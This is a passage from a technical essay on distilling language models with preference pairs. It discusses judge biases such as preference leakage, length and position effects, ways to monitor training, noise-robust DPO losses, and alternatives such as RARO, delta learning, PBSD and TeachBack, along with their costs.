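A related bias can favour the student when its own teacher is the judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a copy of the same student on each set of answers, then had all three models judge the copies against one another. Their leakage score is the percentage by which a copy's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under that teacher and the rival teacher. For Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6 percent. For a copy with an average win rate of 50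 percent, that would mean winning about 62 percent of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38 percent of those judged by the other.

The effect was close to zero between students of GPT-4o and Llama. It also shrank as the judge became less closely related to the teacher. The score was 8.9 percent with judges from the same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo for a student of GPT-4o, and 2.8 percent with older models from the same families.

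Li and colleagues also report a much lower score for DPO, 5.2 percent, but leakage with origin labels may well be closer to the higher figure. In their DPO test, the related model only chose between answers that other models had written. With origin labels, the teacher writes every chosen answer, and the student learns to imitate its text, much as in fine-tuning.

The judges in these experiments did about as well as chance or worse at recognising their own students' answers, but a small classifier correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4 percent of the time. So a judge's failure to recognise an answer doesn't rule out leakage. Style seems to be part of the cause, since rewriting the answers in a neutral style cut the score for students of GPT and Gemini from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. On a separate set of human-labelled pairs, however, paraphrasing didn't reduce GPT-4's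 bias toward its students. Adjusting the judge's scores with a held-out set worked better and cut the measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

None of these studies measured how leakage and self-preference combine when a student is compared with its own teacher. If the judge favors the teacher's style, a student that copies it will approach a 50% win rate whether or not its content improves. A student that improves by writing differently will get no credit for style and too little for content. Using a judge from an unrelated model family avoids most of these errors.

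Length is another confounder, because students often get wordier. In Tsai and colleagues' Mistral run, the student's answers averaged 806 characters in the first round and 2,951 in the third, when the teacher's averaged 1,446. Over the same period, the student's rating rose from 3.48 to 4.13. Comparing only pairs of similar length would show how much of the gain remains, though prompts where the lengths match may not be typical.

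The effect of answer order is easier to deal with. Tsai and colleagues always showed the teacher's answer last, so any preference for early or late answers hurt or helped the teacher every time. Judging each pair in both orders cancels a constant preference for one position. The share of verdicts that flip is also an easy way to measure how unsure the judge is.

### The falling scores of answers that never changed

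In both studies of DNO, the average score of the teacher's answers fell as the student improved, even though the teacher had written them before training began. It fell from 4.99 to 4.59 over three rounds in Rosset and colleagues' run, and from 4.86 to 4.26 in Tsai and colleagues' Llama run. Rosset and colleagues did not know whether this was a harmless artefact or a sign of a deeper problem.

A student can reach parity on average scores partly because the teacher's score falls. In the Llama run, the student went from 1.58 points behind the teacher to 0.26 ahead, and the fall in the teacher's score accounts for 0.60 of those 1.84 points, about a third.

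Tsai and colleagues offer two explanations for the teacher's lower scores, but their data can't separate them. Each round used new prompts, which may have been harder. The judge also scored all six answers side by side, so better student answers may have made the teacher's look worse.

Rosset and colleagues' restricted run, which trained only on confirmed teacher wins, used the same number of prompts in each round as the full run, and most likely the same prompts. In the third round the teacher scored 4.87 in the restricted run and 4.59 in the full run, so harder prompts can't fully explain the lower score. A stronger student can't fully explain it either, at least by the judge's scores. The students' averages were nearly equal in that round, at 5.21 and 5.25, and in the second round the teacher scored lower next to the *lower*-scoring student. But the student in the full run wrote longer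 answers, averaging 671 words against 359 in the second round and 361 against 256 in the third. The teacher's answers may have looked thin by comparison, though two runs are too few to tell.

A simple test would be to keep a fixed set of prompts and teacher answers and have the judge score those answers twice each round, once alone and once next to the current student's answers. If the teacher's score falls only when the student's answers are present, the comparison is causing the drop. If it also falls when the teacher's answers are scored alone, the judge has changed, which can happen when a provider updates a model.

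### When the student may be better than the judge

A judge that can't follow an answer is close to guessing, so it disagrees with about half of the labels regardless of which answer is better. Suppose the student's answer is better 80 percent of the time and the judge is right only 55 percent of the time. The disagreement rate is then 53 percent, close to the 50 percent expected at parity. The correction formula would recover the 80 percent, but with a $J$ of 0.10 it multiplies every sampling error by ten.

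There is little direct evidence on how well a model can judge a student that has surpassed it. The nearest case here is Fiedler's biology result, where Mistral Large could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Mistral Large is much larger than Gemma, so a judge can fail even when it isn't weaker than the student.

Checkable tasks are the best option, because unit tests can check a program without a judge that is better at programming than the student. Where the final answer isn't checkable, the judge may do better if it has a reference solution, search results or the output of the student's code. For the remaining prompts, a developer needs specialists to label a small sample. If a judge is right 80 percent of the time, 200 expert labels measure its accuracy with a margin of error of about 5.5 points, which is small enough to distinguish it from random guessing between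 two answers.

Testing the judge with planted errors takes less work. Someone changes a number or reverses a step in one of the student's answers, and the judge has to choose between the original and the altered version. A judge that can't tell which is better is no use for that type of prompt. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the judge may still miss the subtler mistakes a strong student makes.

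### A procedure for monitoring

The following proposed procedure combines parts of the methods above with standard statistics, but the combination and the thresholds are untested.

Before the first round, a developer would set aside about 800 prompts for each important type of request, with teacher answers, and a second set for the final evaluation. The teacher would also take every test whose answers can be checked. The developer would choose a judge from a different model family and have people label about 200 pairs of answers, replacing them with new pairs as the student changes.

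| What to log each round | Result that calls for action | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Student win rate by type of prompt, in both orders, with intervals | The upper end of the interval reaches 50% for some type | Have a judge relabel the pairs of that type |
| Disagreement with the labels on 500 training pairs, corrected for judge error | The corrected rate is above 40% | Relabel the whole set |
| Each checkable task, with gains and losses | A fall of more than two standard errors at two checkpoints in a row | Stop and return to the earlier checkpoint |
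| Held-out accuracy of a new classifier | Below 60% | Take smaller steps, or stop if the win rate is also near 50% |
| Log-probability per token of held-out teacher answers, compared with the original model | A fall over a whole round while the margin grows | Stop and change the learning rate or the loss |
| The judge's $J$, the share of verdicts that flip with order, and its scores for fixed teacher answers | The interval for $J$ includes zero, or the fixed scores move | Ignore the judge's win rates and rely on experts and checkable tasks |

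Relabelling deliberately starts before the student matches the teacher. With 800 prompts, it starts at a measured win rate of about 46.5 percent, when a little over half of the labels are still right. Judging some pairs too early only adds extra calls, whereas waiting for proof that the student is ahead could mean several more rounds of training it to be worse. The DNO experiments support letting the student's answers win, but they don't show at what win rate to start relabelling.

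Stopping a run needs stronger evidence because it gives up any further improvement. A developer who checks five types of prompt over four rounds makes 20 tests. At the 5 percent significance level, they should expect about one false alarm even if nothing has changed. Before ending the run, it makes sense to repeat the test that raised the alarm, using new prompts.

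## What can replace the assumption, and when is it worth keeping?

A developer whose audit finds too many wrong labels can correct for them in the loss, get better labels, or build different pairs. Each option replaces the assumption that the teacher is better with something else, such as an estimated error rate, a checker, or a difference between two other models. Several still use the teacher as the target, so they may make training more stable without raising the best performance the student can reach.

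### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Suppose the developer estimates that a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong. Let $z$ be the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, and let $\ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$ be the ordinary DPO loss. Label smoothing treats every pair as partly reversed. Robust DPO instead subtracts the expected effect of the reversed labels, so that on average the loss equals what correct labels would have given. Because $\ell(-z)=\ell(z)+z$, both simplify:

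$$L_{\text{smooth}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-z)=\ell(z)+\varepsilon z$$

$$L_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}=\ell(z)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,z$$

Smoothing penalises a large gap, while robust DPO rewards one. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes at the start of a round, relative to ordinary DPO. It also shows the gap at which the smoothed loss is lowest.

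| Error rate $\varepsilon$ | First step, smoothing | Best gap, smoothing | First step, robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 2.20 | 1.25 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 2.5 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 5 |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 10 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 50 |

At an error rate of one half, smoothing reduces the first step to zero and the robust loss divides by zero. Problems start at much lower error rates because the estimated rate is uncertain. In the earlier audit example, which used 500 pairs and an imperfect judge, the interval for the error rate ran from 33 to 47 percent. Robust DPO would multiply the first step by 2.9 at the low end and by 17 at the high end.

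Robust DPO also assumes that errors are random. Dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ undoes the dilution that random flips cause. The errors in origin labels aren't random, so the correction only pulls the student harder toward the teacher. At an error rate of 40 percent, the first training step points in the same direction but is five times as strong. The robust loss also has no lower bound on a single pair, so a student that memorises its training pairs can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap without limit.

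Smoothing is safer because it gives each pair a finite optimal gap, which limits memorisation, and weakens the pull toward teacher answers as the student catches up. If the smoothing parameter $\varepsilon$ equals the student win rate $w$, the first step is multiplied by $1-2w$, which is also the average pull toward teacher answers when a judge decides every pair. Unlike a judge, however, smoothing does not distinguish the teacher's good answers from its bad ones. With or without smoothing, a student that already matches the teacher's distribution cannot reduce its loss by changing, so smoothing does not raise the ceiling on what the student can learn.

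### A critic that can declare a tie

Methods that train a critic to prefer the teacher have a particular problem near the target. When the two answers are indistinguishable, the critic has to guess, and the student gets rewards that amount to coin flips. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, let the critic call a tie instead. Their method, RARO, trains one language model in two roles. As the policy, it reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the critic, it compares that answer with an expert's and picks one of them or declares a tie. The rewards are:

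| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | $\tau_{\text{crit}}$ | $\tau_{\text{pol}}$ |

Both tie rewards lie between 0 and 1. If a critic assigns a 55 percent probability to one answer being the expert's, its expected reward for picking that answer is 0.55. If $\tau_{\text{crit}}$ is 0.6, the critic does better by calling a tie. Once the policy and expert write alike, the critic calls a tie on every attempt, so each earns the same $\tau_{\text{pol}}$. The reinforcement learning step compares attempts with one another, so equal rewards leave the policy unchanged.

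RARO beat the best methods that also lacked an answer checker by 13.7 points on a number puzzle and 8.2 points on mathematics. RARO led by 19.1 points on poetry, where GPT-5 compared the results with expert poems. The competing methods included three rounds of DPO in which the expert always won. RARO also trains the model to reason at length, so these margins don't isolate the effect of allowing ties, but Cai and colleagues report that removing ties hurt performance.

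Allowing a tie means the critic no longer has to pick a loser when the student matches the expert, but the expert's quality remains the ceiling. Although the critic is told to choose the better answer, its reward depends on identifying the expert's. It would therefore still earn a point for voting against a student poem that was recognisably better than the expert's. This hardly matters on the number puzzle, where an expert answer is just a correct one.

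### Answers that a program can check

For mathematics and code, a checker can supply the preference label, so the student's answers can win. The checker has to be good, because bad programs will pass weak unit tests and faulty reasoning can produce a correct final number.

Correct labels don't guarantee that DPO will work. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* reuses attempts from a teacher's own reinforcement learning, each already marked by a checker. When a problem has both correct and incorrect attempts, it pairs one of each, so the teacher wrote both answers. Five smaller students trained on these pairs with DPO or imitated the correct attempts, in the same order.

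DPO matched or beat imitation for most students. But it left the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 near its starting accuracy, and it trailed imitation for a 1.2-billion-parameter LFM2.5 model with one of the two mathematics teachers. Before training, these two students assigned the lowest probability to the chosen answers. For them, DPO could widen the gap between chosen and rejected answers while leaving the correct answer unlikely.

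Starting with imitation, on problems the teacher always solved, helped the weak students. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, it raised Gemma-2's score from 4.3 to 17.1 percent. For the three students that already assigned fairly high probability to the teacher's text, it changed the score by at most three points either way. The combined recipe came within 0.4 points of ordinary distillation in mathematics on average and beat it by 0.9 in coding, without requiring new answers from the teacher. Each configuration was trained only once, and the evidence for the link to starting probability comes from only a few students. Still, if a developer replaces origin labels with checked ones and gets a bad result, they should look at the probability the student assigns to the chosen text before blaming the labels.

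### Pairs that leave the student out

Another approach takes both answers from models other than the student and prefers the larger model's. The labels are still based on which model wrote each answer, but their accuracy depends on the gap between those two models, so it doesn't fall as the student improves.

The earlier calculation for SPIN shows why this changes the target. Let $p_{\text{large}}$ and $p_{\text{small}}$ be the two sources. With exact training, the best implicit reward is the log-ratio between them, and the student becomes

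$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{large}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{small}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In the three-answer example, the strong student has a mean quality of 0.875. If the old teacher, at 0.70, supplies the chosen answers and the weak student, at 0.40, supplies the rejected ones, one exact round with $\beta$ at 2 raises the strong student to 0.93. The same chosen answers lowered it to 0.80 when the strong student supplied the rejected answers itself. With the weak student's answers as the rejected ones, the strong student starts from its current position and moves in the direction that leads from a bad model to a better one. ExOPD extrapolates in a similar way, but it starts from the teacher.

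*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested whether real students can improve this way. One toy experiment measured quality by the number of bold section headings in an answer. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 5.9 headings per answer. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, while DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the pairs gave 1.1, and using pairs with equal numbers of headings gave 6.1.

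They also tested general quality, measured by the average score on eight standard benchmarks. The first two rows below use answers from a public preference dataset, excluding those from models about as good as the smaller Llama or better. The labels for these answers come from GPT-4's ratings. In the last row, the student's own answer is always labeled better than a smaller model's, which reverses the usual rule.

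| Student and pairs | Before training | Fine-tuning on chosen answers | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, weak public answers | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 8B, weak public answers | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 8B, own answers over Llama 3B's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

The gains are small, but fine-tuning on the same chosen answers made the students worse every time. In the last row, the chosen answers are the student's own, so they can't teach it anything it doesn't already do. By the earlier cancellation argument, nearly all of the learning must come from the rejected answers, which show the student what a weaker model does. When Geng and colleagues reversed the pairs in that row, the score fell to 63.2.

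Geng and colleagues based their larger test on Tülu 3, an open recipe that collects answers from several strong models and has GPT-4o pick the winners, at a cost of about $10,000. They kept its prompts and its 8-billion-parameter student but used no judge, and always labeled a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers as better than a 1.5-billion-parameter one's. The 3-billion-parameter model was no stronger than the student. The trained student matched Tülu 3 on an average of eleven benchmarks, and generating its data took about 6 percent of the original computation. The method needed chosen answers that were not much worse than the student's own. Beyond that, the size of the gap between the two Qwen models mattered most.

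The Olmo 3 recipe also uses pairs of this kind, but in Lambert's example the chosen answers come from a much larger model, so it provides less evidence about whether weak chosen answers are enough.

The developer has to trust that the direction of training leads to better answers, and the 81 headings are an example of what can happen when it only partly does. A larger model may also write longer answers or use more lists, and DPO will exaggerate those habits too. Nothing in the loss stops the student from taking a habit too far. I therefore expect a single short run to be safer than SPIN-style rounds, because each new round would push the student further in the same direction.

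### The same model with extra information

A teacher can also be the student itself with a reference solution in its prompt. Yu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Based Self-Distillation*, build pairs from this teacher's answer $y_T$ and the current student's answer $y_S$, and always prefer $y_T$. Their method, PBSD, uses the teacher as the reference model:

$$L_{\text{PBSD}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{te}}(y_T\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_S\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{te}}(y_S\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

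This is DPKD's loss without the division by length. Yu and colleagues derive it from an objective that combines closeness to the teacher with a reward, and they prove that the ideal solution does at least as well as the teacher on that objective. The proof is correct, but the algorithm receives only origin labels, not rewards, so the student can still at best match the teacher, as in SPIN.

A teacher that sees the solution can be much more accurate than the student. On eleven competition problems chosen because a 4-billion-parameter student usually failed them, the student succeeded in 16 of 132 attempts, and the same model succeeded in 131 when shown the solution. The student can't fully reach that accuracy without the solution, but labels that favor the teacher are unlikely to be wrong about which of the two gets more answers right.

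PBSD raised the mathematics average from 61.5 to 65.2 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, from 60.9 to 64.0 at 4 billion and from 37.3 to 44.3 at 1.7 billion. These averages were 0.5 to 1.1 points above those of ordinary on-policy self-distillation. PBSD also had the best score on choosing software tools at every size, but it led the next method by at most about three of the 94 test examples. Its scores on one competition stayed roughly level up to 1,000 training steps, while those of ordinary self-distillation peaked early and declined.

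PBSD keeps its teacher fixed at the initial model. Replacing it with the latest student every five steps lowered the average slightly, from 64.0 to 63.4, so updating the teacher doesn't necessarily help.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TeachBack*, do let the teacher move, and train it on preferences too. One model plays both roles. The student role sees only the problem, while the teacher role also sees the last part of a reference solution, presented as working notes that it should check. Let $c_S$ and $c_T$ be the two prompts. Each answer gets a score for how much more likely it has become, per token, since training began:

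$$A^{c}(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid c)}$$

The two losses then prefer opposite answers:

$$L_{\text{student}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\big(\beta[A^{c_S}(y_T)-A^{c_S}(y_S)]\big)$$

$$L_{\text{teacher}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\big(\beta[A^{c_T}(y_S)-A^{c_T}(y_T)]\big)$$

TeachBack trains the model to prefer the teacher's answer when the prompt contains only the problem, and the student's answer when the prompt also contains the notes. The preference is reversed in the second case because a model given the solution tends to write a short, confident derivation and skip the exploring and checking that a student without the solution needs. The total loss weights the student's part by $1-\lambda$ and the teacher's by $\lambda$. VISTA also moves its teacher toward the student, but mainly on answers that a checker accepts, whereas TeachBack does so on every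 pair.

Ji and colleagues state that their label records an answer's origin and doesn't assume that every teacher answer is correct. Reversing the label doesn't imply that the student is more accurate, either. This is a fair defence against the objection that the labels are false, but their own experiment shows that the teacher's text may not be worth imitating.

They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model with four values of $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ at 0, where the teacher always wins, the mathematics average was 45.4. It was 47.5 at 0.25 and 54.0 at both 0.75 and 1. The untrained model scored 53.2 in the main comparison. Always preferring the teacher therefore seems to have lowered the average by almost eight points, even though about 94 to 99 percent of the teacher's completed answers were correct. The student's answers also got shorter, from about 6,600 to 6,000 tokens.

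The benefit of the student's part of the loss is less clear. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 removes that part, and the run without it ended at the same score as the run with $\lambda$ at 0.75, although the 0.75 run had a higher peak. In the main experiments, which used shorter training answers, TeachBack improved the mathematics average by 4.3 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 2.2 at 4 billion and 2.5 at 8 billion, and improved logic puzzle scores by 3.9 to 7.5 points.

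Ji and colleagues also ran PBSD and found almost no improvement in mathematics. PBSD's average scores were within half a point of the untrained model's at all three model sizes. They used different training problems and a lower learning rate than Yu and colleagues, so the results don't contradict each other, but PBSD's gains evidently depend on the setup.

Unlike SPIN, TeachBack has no fixed ceiling. Roughly, training moves each role toward the other, and the losses don't determine where they meet. During training, the teacher's answers grew from about 3,000 to 4,900 tokens and copied less from the notes. Ji and colleagues wanted these changes, but moving toward the student could also teach the teacher role the student's mistakes. The notes presumably limit this, but a developer would still want to keep checking the teacher's accuracy.

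### What judging costs

The most general replacement is to have a judge compare the teacher's and student's answers and allow either to win, as in DNO. This requires a judge that can tell which answer is better, and it costs money. Tsai and colleagues report that a three-round run on 64,000 prompts took about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o and 35 to 45 hours on four A100 GPUs.

Only about half of those calls were for judging. The other half generated the teacher's answers, which the always-teacher rule also needs unless a dataset already supplies them. In each round, judging took about two hours with the calls run in parallel, sampling took three to four, and training took six to eight, so dropping the judge would have saved roughly a sixth of the time.

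Judging can be made cheaper by using fewer student answers or an open model as the judge. The length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o was 44.9 percent with one student answer per prompt and 43.9 percent with five, so the judge could have read two answers per prompt instead of six. Tsai and colleagues also replaced GPT-4o as the judge of training pairs. Using the open 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 kept 62 percent of the gain in that win rate for their Llama student, and using a large Mistral model kept 82 percent for their Mistral student. GPT-4o still scored the final results, so some of the shortfall may come from it favoring students trained on its own judgments.

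### When to keep the rule

Always preferring the teacher is reasonable when the student is far behind. One of the pruned students in the daDPO experiments won only 7 percent of its comparisons with the teacher, so a judge would have changed few labels. But the teacher must be better at something the student can learn from the teacher's text. TeachBack's teacher was more accurate than its student, yet always preferring the teacher still did harm. A developer should therefore confirm the gap with an audit and test the student after the first round.

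Sometimes the goal is for the student to write like the teacher. A company may want every answer to follow its house style, or want the model to decline certain requests in a set form. If the teacher's answers define that style or policy, the "chosen" label is correct by definition, and the developer wants the student to stop at the teacher's level. Training also pushes the student to match the teacher in every other way, so it helps if the teacher edits the student's own answers and changes only what the policy covers. Plain fine-tuning has the same target and is worth trying first.

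Origin labels depend only on whether the teacher or the student wrote an answer, so they are also available when the answer can't be judged. PBSD trains on at most the first 1,024 tokens of each answer, while full solutions to the hard competition problems averaged about 42,000 tokens for the student and 18,000 for the teacher. So most of its pairs probably contain unfinished solutions, with no final answer for a checker to mark.

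Finally, a developer with a good dataset but no money for a judge can use SPIN, which needs no outside calls. SPACE or T-SPIN can make it more stable at little extra cost. I would still run only one or two rounds and test the result against plain fine-tuning, because the early rounds bring most of the gain and have the most reliable labels. If two other models of clearly different quality are available, pairing their responses costs little more and doesn't limit the student to matching its teacher.

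| Method | What it trusts | Ceiling | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher always wins | The teacher's text is worth copying | The teacher | No judging |
| Label smoothing or robust DPO | The estimated error rate, and for robust DPO that errors are random | The teacher | A small audit |
| RARO's critic with ties | The expert's answers | The expert | Reinforcement learning in two roles |
| Judged pairs (DNO) | The judge | What the judge can recognise as better | About 63,000 judging calls in three rounds |
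| Checked answers | The checker | What the checker can verify | Several attempts per problem |
| Larger model over smaller model | The difference between them is mostly quality | None built in, but bad habits can grow too | Two answers per prompt, possibly from small models |
| PBSD | A reference solution makes the model a better teacher | The initial model with the solution in view | Reference solutions and two answers per prompt |
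| TeachBack | Each role has something to teach the other | Wherever the two roles meet | Reference solutions, and scoring each answer under both prompts |
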